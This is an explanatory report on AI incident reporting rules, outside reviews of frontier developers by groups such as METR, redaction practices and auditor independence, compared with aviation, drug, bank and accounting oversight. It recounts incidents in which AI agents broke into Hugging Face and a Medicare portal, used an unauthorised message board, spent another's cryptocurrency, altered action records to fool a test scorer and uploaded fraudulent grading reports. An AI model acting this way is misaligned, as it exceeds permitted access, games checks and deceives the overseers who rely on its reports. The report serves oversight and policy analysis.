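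An incident report under California's SB 53 can be short. It must include the date, a plain description of the event, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Developers and members of the public file reports through a confidential portal, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the Office of Emergency Services. The office does not have to start publishing anonymised annual summaries until 2027, so the public does not yet know whether any developer has filed a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the local news site Mission Local.

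Developers have published more than these laws appear to require. In September OpenAI began posting reports of its agents' misbehaviour under a new disclosure framework, and by mid-October its page listed 19 incidents. They dated from January to 6 October, but most happened in May or June, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents.

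### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case is the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The dates below come from OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
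|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff responded to an outage that agents had caused, made repairs and let the tests resume |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face was at its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, whose own security team had detected and stopped the intrusion, disclosed it publicly |
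| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | An OpenAI security alert led staff to discover that their own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its role |

The victim found the breach before the developer did. Some of OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs almost two months earlier, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Similarly, TWA's pilots had not received United's warning, but at OpenAI both groups worked for the same company. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

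The Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The law's category for deception is less clear. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk and does not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The state had already given its view when METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out, sixteen days after the hearing. It reported that agents had tried to alter the records of their own actions to fool the test's automated scorer. About 7 per cent of the transcripts examined contained successful alterations, all small. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception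 of OpenAI, so the exception may not apply. A regulator would still have to decide whether a scorer counts as monitoring and whether the risk had materially increased.

The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, would probably have covered the attack as a serious cybersecurity breach. The five-day reporting deadline would have run from about 20 July, when OpenAI connected its models to the intrusion. The Code also requires an update at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

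Follow-up reports matter because first accounts are often incomplete. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. A week later, it added that they had also used accounts on four other services. METR concluded in August that the models had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI had invited METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit research group, to investigate. Three researchers spent a total of six days at the company and found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine the company's own investigation or its planned remedies. The report could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but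 not why OpenAI's staff failed to stop them.

METR took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and thought the invitation set an excellent precedent. But its researchers wrote that they were aware a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some judgement calls during drafting, although they stood by their conclusions. The National Transportation Safety Board does not need a company's invitation to investigate, so its investigators have less reason to worry that criticism will shut them out of future investigations.

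Members of Congress have had to ask for information by letter. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) requested a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. The Office of Representative Casar complained that the company had not released the logs he had asked for.

### Eighty-three days to tell Australia

At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

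OpenAI found the breach during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. The company waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The email described a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified and used to read files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

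The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

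SB 53 would not have solved this problem. The breach injured nobody, so it was probably not reportable. If it had been, a report would have been due by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before OpenAI's email, but it would have gone to California. The law does not require a developer to notify the owner of a system its agent enters.

SB 53's deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. In October, OpenAI published four incidents from June, three of which it had discovered in August or September. In one of these, a model spent money from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September. A developer with weak automated monitoring thus gets more time to report, and one that never looks for incidents may never have to report them. New York's standard of "reasonable belief", which the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison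 Chart* (2026) contrasts with California's 15 days, could start the reporting period before an investigation is complete, but the developer still has to notice something first.

The press has revealed other incidents. Mission Local mentions a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website by agents in May. The company had not previously disclosed the incident. Developers rely on AI models to search their records for incidents, and those models can misbehave too. In the incident of 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

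### Whether aviation's bargain would work for AI

Pilots have a strong personal reason to want hazards fixed because they are on board, whereas an AI developer's employees are rarely among the people their agents harm. Airlines also lose little by sharing safety lessons because they compete mainly on fares and routes. A detailed account of an AI failure, however, can show rivals how a developer trains its models, and OpenAI kept some details out of METR's report for this reason.

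Plane crashes are also hard to hide, so an investigation starts whether or not the airline wants one. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but Services Australia did not know about the Medicare breach until OpenAI's email. Some harms from AI are even harder to see. If a chatbot gives thousands of people slightly bad medical advice, few of them will connect a later illness with the conversation, just as doctors miss most side effects. Regulators could look for such harms by comparing complaints about different models, using the same kind of ratio that drug regulators use. They would also need something like Sentinel, because complaints would cover only a small part of the harm.

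Protecting people who report incidents seems to make them report more. Danish air traffic controllers once risked prosecution if they reported their own errors. In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory but confidential and, in most cases, free of punishment. Controllers filed about 980 reports in the first year, far more than before.

ASRS, however, protects individuals, while AI laws penalise companies. An engineer who reports a near miss has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear dismissal, which is a matter for whistleblower law. The company fears fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, after the company had published its account. Lawyers at other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer, even though the suit was over the attack, not the disclosure.

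An AI regulator could waive fines for unintended near misses that a developer reports within a few days of noticing them, and bar the use of the report itself in court. Victims and prosecutors could still use logs, emails and other evidence, as the FAA can use radar records. Immunity should not be broader than this, because it would leave victims without compensation and let developers escape liability for careless testing by reporting their accidents promptly. In aviation, ASRS protection excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. By the same standard, OpenAI would have received no protection for the attack on Hugging Face.

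A reporting system should collect incidents like the message board that OpenAI's team saw in May. A short confidential report could have prompted other developers to check whether their own agents were communicating in the same way. The body that receives these reports should not also impose fines, which rules out the state attorneys general.

Entering somebody else's system without permission should count as an incident rather than a near miss, even if it causes no measurable damage. The developer should have to tell a regulator and the system's owner within days, through a contact monitored around the clock. Ziosi also wants California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The most serious cases need an investigator with legal powers as well. StateScoop describes a proposal for companies in Utah's AI testing programme to pledge to publish the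 findings of their investigations, as the National Transportation Safety Board does, but the companies would still be investigating themselves.

Removing names protects a pilot because thousands of others could have filed the same report. Few companies build frontier models, so anyone who followed the news would recognize OpenAI in a report about 1,200 agents using a message board, even without its name. The receiving body could instead send technical warnings privately to all frontier developers at once, and publish an account of the fault after several of them had found it in their own systems.

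## What outside reviewers are allowed to see and publish

Outside reviewers of AI mostly work under contracts with the developer that determine what they can see and what they may tell the public. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI chose the two and a half weeks of events that the researchers could examine. An American drug company cannot limit an FDA inspection in that way.

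### The powers of drug inspectors and bank examiners

An FDA inspector may enter a drug factory at any reasonable time after showing credentials and a written notice. For prescription medicines, the inspector may examine records, processes and controls, copy documents and take samples, though the law excludes most data on finances, prices and sales. If a company delays or refuses an inspection, its drugs legally count as adulterated, and it may not sell them. Inspectors usually arrive at American plants unannounced. Foreign plants have often had weeks of notice, as Ranbaxy did, but in May 2025 the FDA said it would make more surprise visits abroad.

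The public can learn some of what FDA inspectors find, such as that a factory threw away test results, but not how the factory makes its drugs. Inspectors give the company a list of the faults they found. The FDA publishes its warning letters, its overall grade for most inspections and many of the lists, with trade secrets blacked out. An official who reveals a trade secret commits a crime.

Bank examiners have wider access but publish less of what they find. The OCC's examiners may look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. They rate the bank from 1 to 5, and the bank is not allowed to reveal its rating, partly because a bad one could start a run. The public sees the bank's quarterly accounts, formal enforcement orders and, for the largest banks, stress test results.

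This secrecy can hide the examiners' mistakes as well as the bank's. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. Depositors learned of them seven weeks later from the Federal Reserve's own review, which also found that the supervisors had done too little to make the bank fix its problems.

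In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority that METR has over it. That legal difference is real, since a bank cannot send its examiners away. The EU's AI Office is closer to a bank supervisor, because it can fine a developer that refuses it documents or access to a model, including the source code. But it must protect trade secrets, so the public may not learn much.

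### What public documents reveal

Outside reviewers don't need permission to study what developers publish. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public information to score 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. A zero could mean that a company had poor security, or that it had good security but had not described it publicly.

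The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, checks whether developers disclose 100 kinds of information. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had changed many of the questions and some of the companies assessed, which may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The index measures openness, so a company with dangerous practices could still score 100 by disclosing them.

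### What each kind of access can support

Researchers distinguish several kinds of access, often called black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box. A reviewer may have more than one.

| Access | What the reviewer can do | Claims it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Send prompts and read the answers | The model fails in a certain way, at a certain rate on the prompts tried | Whether an untried prompt would reveal something worse |
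| Partial internals (grey-box) | See the probability of each word or the full written reasoning, or retrain the model through the developer's interface | How close the model came to a bad answer; whether it can do something it normally refuses to do | What happens inside the model when it writes nothing down |
| Full weights (white-box) | Examine and alter internal activity; retrain the model freely | Whether behaviour changes when the reviewer suppresses signs that the model recognises a test | Where the developer uses the model, and with what permissions |
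| Records and staff (outside-the-box) | Read logs, training data and minutes; interview employees | Whether the developer ran a promised test or monitored its agents | How the model would behave in situations the records do not cover |

In March 2025 Anthropic researchers tested how much access matters. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting faults in the software that scores models during training. Four teams who did not know the goal tried to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send queries, failed. The exercise involved only one model, and it does not show whether the weights or the data helped more, because the successful teams had both.

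Giving outsiders access to records can also help a developer find its own mistakes. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for unauthorised internet access and found three break-ins. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

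### Why the top two assurance levels are out of reach

The four AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The checks below are invented to illustrate the levels, using a hypothetical developer that says its monitor reads 90 per cent of its agents' sessions.

| Level | How an auditor might check the claim | What the auditor still takes on trust |
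|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Ask for the figures and test the monitor on sample sessions | The developer's count of sessions |
| AAL-2 | Interview staff and compare the count with internal logs and computing bills | That the logs and bills are complete |
| AAL-3 | Collect the counts directly from the developer's systems | That no important system is hidden |
| AAL-4 | Account for all the developer's computers and verify what ran on them | Nothing that could conceal a serious deception |

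The top two levels are technically hard to reach because they need evidence a dishonest developer could not fake. Cryptographic proofs are still too slow for this, and a developer with its own data centre could forge the signed statements that chips produce. An auditor would also need to rule out a secret training run on computers rented elsewhere, and there is no established way to do that.

Few outside groups have enough skilled staff to examine a whole company in this depth, and developers would have to trust those groups with their most valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues want companies and governments to fund research on these problems and run early trials. In the meantime, they suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI model summarise material that the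 auditors are not allowed to read. That would protect secrets, but the auditors would need a way to check the summaries.

### How a review of a safety framework would run

In 2025 Aidan Homewood and colleagues proposed a narrower exercise, the third-party compliance review, in which an outside reviewer assesses whether a developer is following its own safety framework. They compare options for who does the review, what information the reviewer uses, how to judge compliance, what to publish, when to do the review and how the findings should affect the developer's decisions. For each question they suggest a minimal approach and two more demanding ones.

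A review of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex could have started with a list of every Preparedness Framework commitment that applied. The reviewer would then have asked for evidence on each one, such as dated test results, minutes of the meeting that approved the release, and records of how staff used the model in-house. Interviews with the people who ran the tests would have helped reveal gaps in the documents. The reviewer would have marked each commitment as met, not met or unclear, and let OpenAI correct factual errors. The board would have received the full report, and the public would have received a summary.

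From this, the public would have learned facts that the Midas Project could not obtain, including which safeguards OpenAI had in place when its staff began to use the model. It would not have settled what the framework's ambiguous sentence meant, so "unclear" needs to be a possible verdict. A developer with an undemanding framework could also pass easily.

Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that reviews can leak sensitive information, cost money and damage a company's reputation. They think practices from other industries can reduce these problems but not remove them.

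### METR's reviews compared

METR has reviewed developers under several different sets of terms, as the four reviews below show.

| Review | What METR saw | What the developer controlled | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: Anthropic | A full risk report, an internal critique of it, test data and staff interviews | Redactions to the risk report, on which METR commented publicly | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low |
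| February–March 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Each company's most capable internal models, with their full reasoning, and data on how staff used and monitored AI | Release of its own non-public information; the option to withdraw silently | Agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but not a highly robust one |
| October 2026: Anthropic | One internal risk report | A veto on publication, and redaction of any part | The risk from misaligned models was probably low |
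| November 2026: Anthropic | Training and benchmark data, and about 15 staff interviews | Redaction of any non-public information | Models were improving about twice as fast as before |

In the first review, METR examined the argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) that the models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm the argument's main assumptions, then followed up on some of the answers in writing and by phone. An earlier draft of the review listed 23 issues with Anthropic's report, and the final version listed 12, partly because Anthropic had revised the report in response.

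Anthropic also asked METR to judge its redactions. METR considered what was redacted, whether Anthropic's reasons were sound, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small and justified. One redacted passage helped to rule out a large jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, the public version says that METR saw an estimate of the increase in computing power used for training, but it does not give the number. METR did not think its methods would hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

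The early 2026 exercise covered four companies instead of a single risk report. It assessed whether AI agents inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. The companies could not veto the joint publication, and they saw a draft only a week before it came out. But each could withdraw without explanation at any time before it approved the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

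METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses other compromises. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It challenged redactions only when it seemed important enough, partly to preserve good working relationships. METR stands by the report's conclusions.

A reviewer's agreement with a conclusion can hide serious criticism of the evidence. In May 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic report arguing that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low (METR, 2026). METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. When a company publishes a summary of a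 review, it should therefore give the reviewer's opinion of the evidence separately from the reviewer's opinion of the risk.

The October 2026 review was much lighter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have blocked their review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

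Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review could correct the overly favourable impression that the public version gave without revealing the examples.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had far more access for its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. The reviewers saw internal data on computing power, staff numbers and unreleased models' benchmark scores, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not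 asked to.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true factor were near 1.3 or 3. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The team also relied on evidence it could not publish.

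METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Investors also had a reason to want the missing evidence, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

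METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research, which is close to a question of compliance. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

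The public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up research. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but readers of the public version could not have known how close to 2 that estimate was.

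In mid-October, Anthropic announced new terms under which six METR employees have desks and equipment at the company and can use many of its internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. However, it can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

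### Deeper access, fewer published facts

METR published much of its evidence on the Hugging Face attack. Cotra notes that METR described its methods but withheld its prompts and code, and she thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. METR saw far more sensitive material in the November assessment, but readers could check far less of its reasoning. Greater access and less public detail are linked because developers are more willing to show a reviewer their secrets if the published report can leave them out.

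A made-up example shows what this costs the reader. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer is breaking a rule. A shallow review misses 30 per cent of breaches but publishes all its evidence, so other experts would notice a bad judgement. A deep review misses only 10 per cent, but you cannot see its evidence and suspect there is a 20 per cent chance that the reviewer would approve the company whatever it found. If m is the share of breaches that an honest review misses and q is the chance of automatic approval, then for you

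effective miss rate = q + (1 − q)m

This gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28 per cent, for the deep review. If neither review raises false alarms, a clean result lowers your estimate of the chance of a breach from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent in both cases. A regulator who read the evidence and found the reviewer's judgement sound could lower its estimate to about 1 per cent. Deep access is therefore most useful to someone who can read the full report.

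The public has no such reader for the November assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

### How strong the case for secrecy is

Developers give two main reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument has some force even for people who don't care about Anthropic's profits, because anyone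 who thinks AI is advancing too quickly should not want its fastest methods to spread.

Outside reviewers also need good security, because a small nonprofit that holds the secrets of several rival developers is an attractive target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public AI models and ran up a large bill. METR (2026) reports that in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case. Having reviewers work on the developer's premises and equipment reduces the risk of a breach, but the developer may then be able to see which files the reviewers open.

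Commercial secrecy and security don't justify hiding everything a developer would prefer to hide. A training recipe would help a competitor, and a list of a monitor's blind spots would help an attacker. The share of agent sessions that the monitor reads wouldn't help either of them much, and the public needs it to judge whether the developer is keeping its promises.

A rule that reviewers must disclose when a redaction affected a conclusion is easy to follow and reveals no secrets. It worked reasonably well in November, when readers at least knew which findings relied on hidden evidence. In the early 2026 exercise, METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant, and some supporting details were left out without a note. It would be better to mark every redaction with its general subject and reason, and have the reviewer say which ones mattered.

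Brundage and colleagues would send the unredacted report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Regulators could also set a date for releasing the redacted passages, because many training methods lose their commercial value within a few years. Information that would help someone build a weapon or break into a system would need to stay secret longer.

In METR's reviews, the developer has made the final decision on whether a redaction is justified. European drug regulation gives that decision to the regulator. Since 2016 the European Medicines Agency has published the clinical reports that companies submit for new medicines. A company can propose to black out commercially confidential passages, but it must justify each one. In the first year the agency accepted only about a quarter of these proposals, and about 0.01 per cent of the 1.3 million pages it published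 contained a commercial redaction. An AI regulator could rule on developers' redactions in the same way, starting with the questions that Anthropic asked METR to answer in 2025.

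## Who checks, who pays them, and who checks the checkers

A developer that can redact its reviewer's report has usually chosen the reviewer too. In most industries with private auditors, the company also pays the auditor. An auditor who hopes to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody at the company asks for leniency.

Letting developers choose their own auditors can hide problems even when every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer's monitoring has a serious fault that any competent auditor would find 80 per cent of the time. If an official assigns one auditor, that auditor has a 20 per cent chance of missing the fault. If the developer can quietly hire five and publish only the most favourable report, the chance that at least one misses it is about 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵), assuming the auditors' misses are independent. The FDA forbids a similar practice in drug laboratories,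 where a product is retested until a sample passes.

### Enron and the law that followed

Enron, an American energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits and left large debts out of its accounts. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting and other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron because of its aggressive accounting. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it as a client. A month later, after Enron complained about an Andersen specialist who had objected to its accounting, Andersen took him off Enron's work.

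Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as an investigation approached, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all its staff. Its collapse left only four accounting firms large enough to audit most of the biggest companies, so regulators are reluctant to close another.

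The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A committee of the company's independent directors, not its managers, must hire and pay the auditor. The lead partner must hand over to a colleague after five years. If a member of the audit team takes a senior finance job at the client, the audit firm generally can't audit that client for a year.

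Under the Act, the company still pays its auditor but doesn't choose who inspects the auditor's work. The inspectors work for the PCAOB, the oversight board that the Act created. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board, so its income doesn't depend on the accounting firms' approval.

### What the PCAOB finds

Every year, the PCAOB inspects accounting firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors select audits, many because they look risky, and review parts of the auditor's working papers. The most serious kind of finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion when it signed.

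The latest rates come from inspections of 780 audits at 143 firms (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

| Firms inspected | Audits with a Part I.A deficiency, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Big Four plus BDO and Grant Thornton | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
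| Other US firms inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

BDO and Grant Thornton did far worse than the Big Four in PCAOB audit inspections, at 34 and 33 per cent (Flook, 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*).

A deficient audit does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. Of the 312 audits the board reviewed in 2025, one led a company to restate its accounts, according to *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession. Inspectors look for risky audits, so the deficiency rates can't be applied to audits in general, but they do show how often a second check finds that the first was inadequate. In 2023, after two decades of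 inspections, the rate for all firms was still 46 per cent, according to the PCAOB.

George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved as much as the latest figures suggest. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14 to 17 per cent, about twice the published figure. EY's rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent in one year. With 64 audits inspected at each firm, he puts the odds of that drop happening by chance at 1 in 6,000.

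Firms have 30 days to challenge draft findings with the board, and can then appeal to the SEC. Both steps are private. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings inspectors had proposed. His circumstantial evidence is that the board dated last year's four reports on the same day but this year's over nine weeks, and published no study with this year's reports to explain the improvement. He admits that any explanation is speculative. The board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, has since said that it is working to identify the causes.

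The board is weaker than it was. The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish it, though the Senate dropped the proposal. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. The board brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its penalties halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Its budget for 2027 is $350 million (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026), down from about $400 million in 2025. It has also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

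An overseer also has to keep its inspection plans secret from the firms it inspects. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine, and its staff reworked the papers for some of them beforehand. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in training exams. An AI auditor that knew which of its tests an overseer would repeat could do the same.

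### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses or pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution control board. Traditionally the factory hired the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial that the economists ran with the board in 473 factories.

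In an experiment, 233 factories chosen at random moved to a new auditing system, while the other 240 stayed under the old one. In the new system, the board assigned each factory an auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers then visited a random sample of the sites and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed with the repeat measurements earned more.

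Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust from chimneys. The repeat measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as we would expect if auditors were inventing plausible results.

Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than from hiring more honest people.

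The factories' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions follow a bell curve, a fall of that size would make an average factory cleaner than about 58 per cent of factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report to a board that could shut them down.

The experiment introduced random assignment, pooled fees, repeat measurements and bonuses together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Gujarat adopted random assignment more widely in 2015.

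### How much of this would work for AI

Pooled fees would be the easiest part to copy. A regulator could charge each developer a levy and pay the auditors from it. A levy would do little for a group such as METR, which takes no fees from the companies it reviews. A developer can punish METR only by withholding access, so METR would benefit more from an official who assigned it to a company and required that company to give it access.

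Random assignment is harder because AI auditors are few and specialised. A group that studies deceptive models may be unable to judge a safeguard against biological weapons, and a developer can reasonably worry about an unfamiliar group's security. An official could vet auditors for skill and security, then draw at random from those who qualify. If four groups qualified, last year's auditor would have a one-in-four chance of returning to the same company, and the developer could not improve those odds for an auditor it liked.

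A second team can recheck an auditor's measurements more easily than its judgements. The team could rerun a random fifth of the tests or reread a fifth of the agent sessions that the auditor sampled. If the auditor had falsified ten results, there would be about an 89 per cent chance that at least one would be rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Results from language models vary from run to run, so the team would have to look for differences too large to be chance. It would struggle to recheck a judgement such as "the risk of sabotage is low", because there is no measurement to repeat.

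The fall in pollution is the hardest result to transfer to AI. In Gujarat the auditor's report went to a public body with the power to act on it, but under the White House accord the report goes to a committee of the developer's own board. More truthful reports might change little under the accord unless someone outside the company also received them.

### Letting Boeing certify Boeing

Aviation relies on company insiders more than finance does. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees because manufacturers have more engineers, and those engineers know the aircraft better. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated duties.

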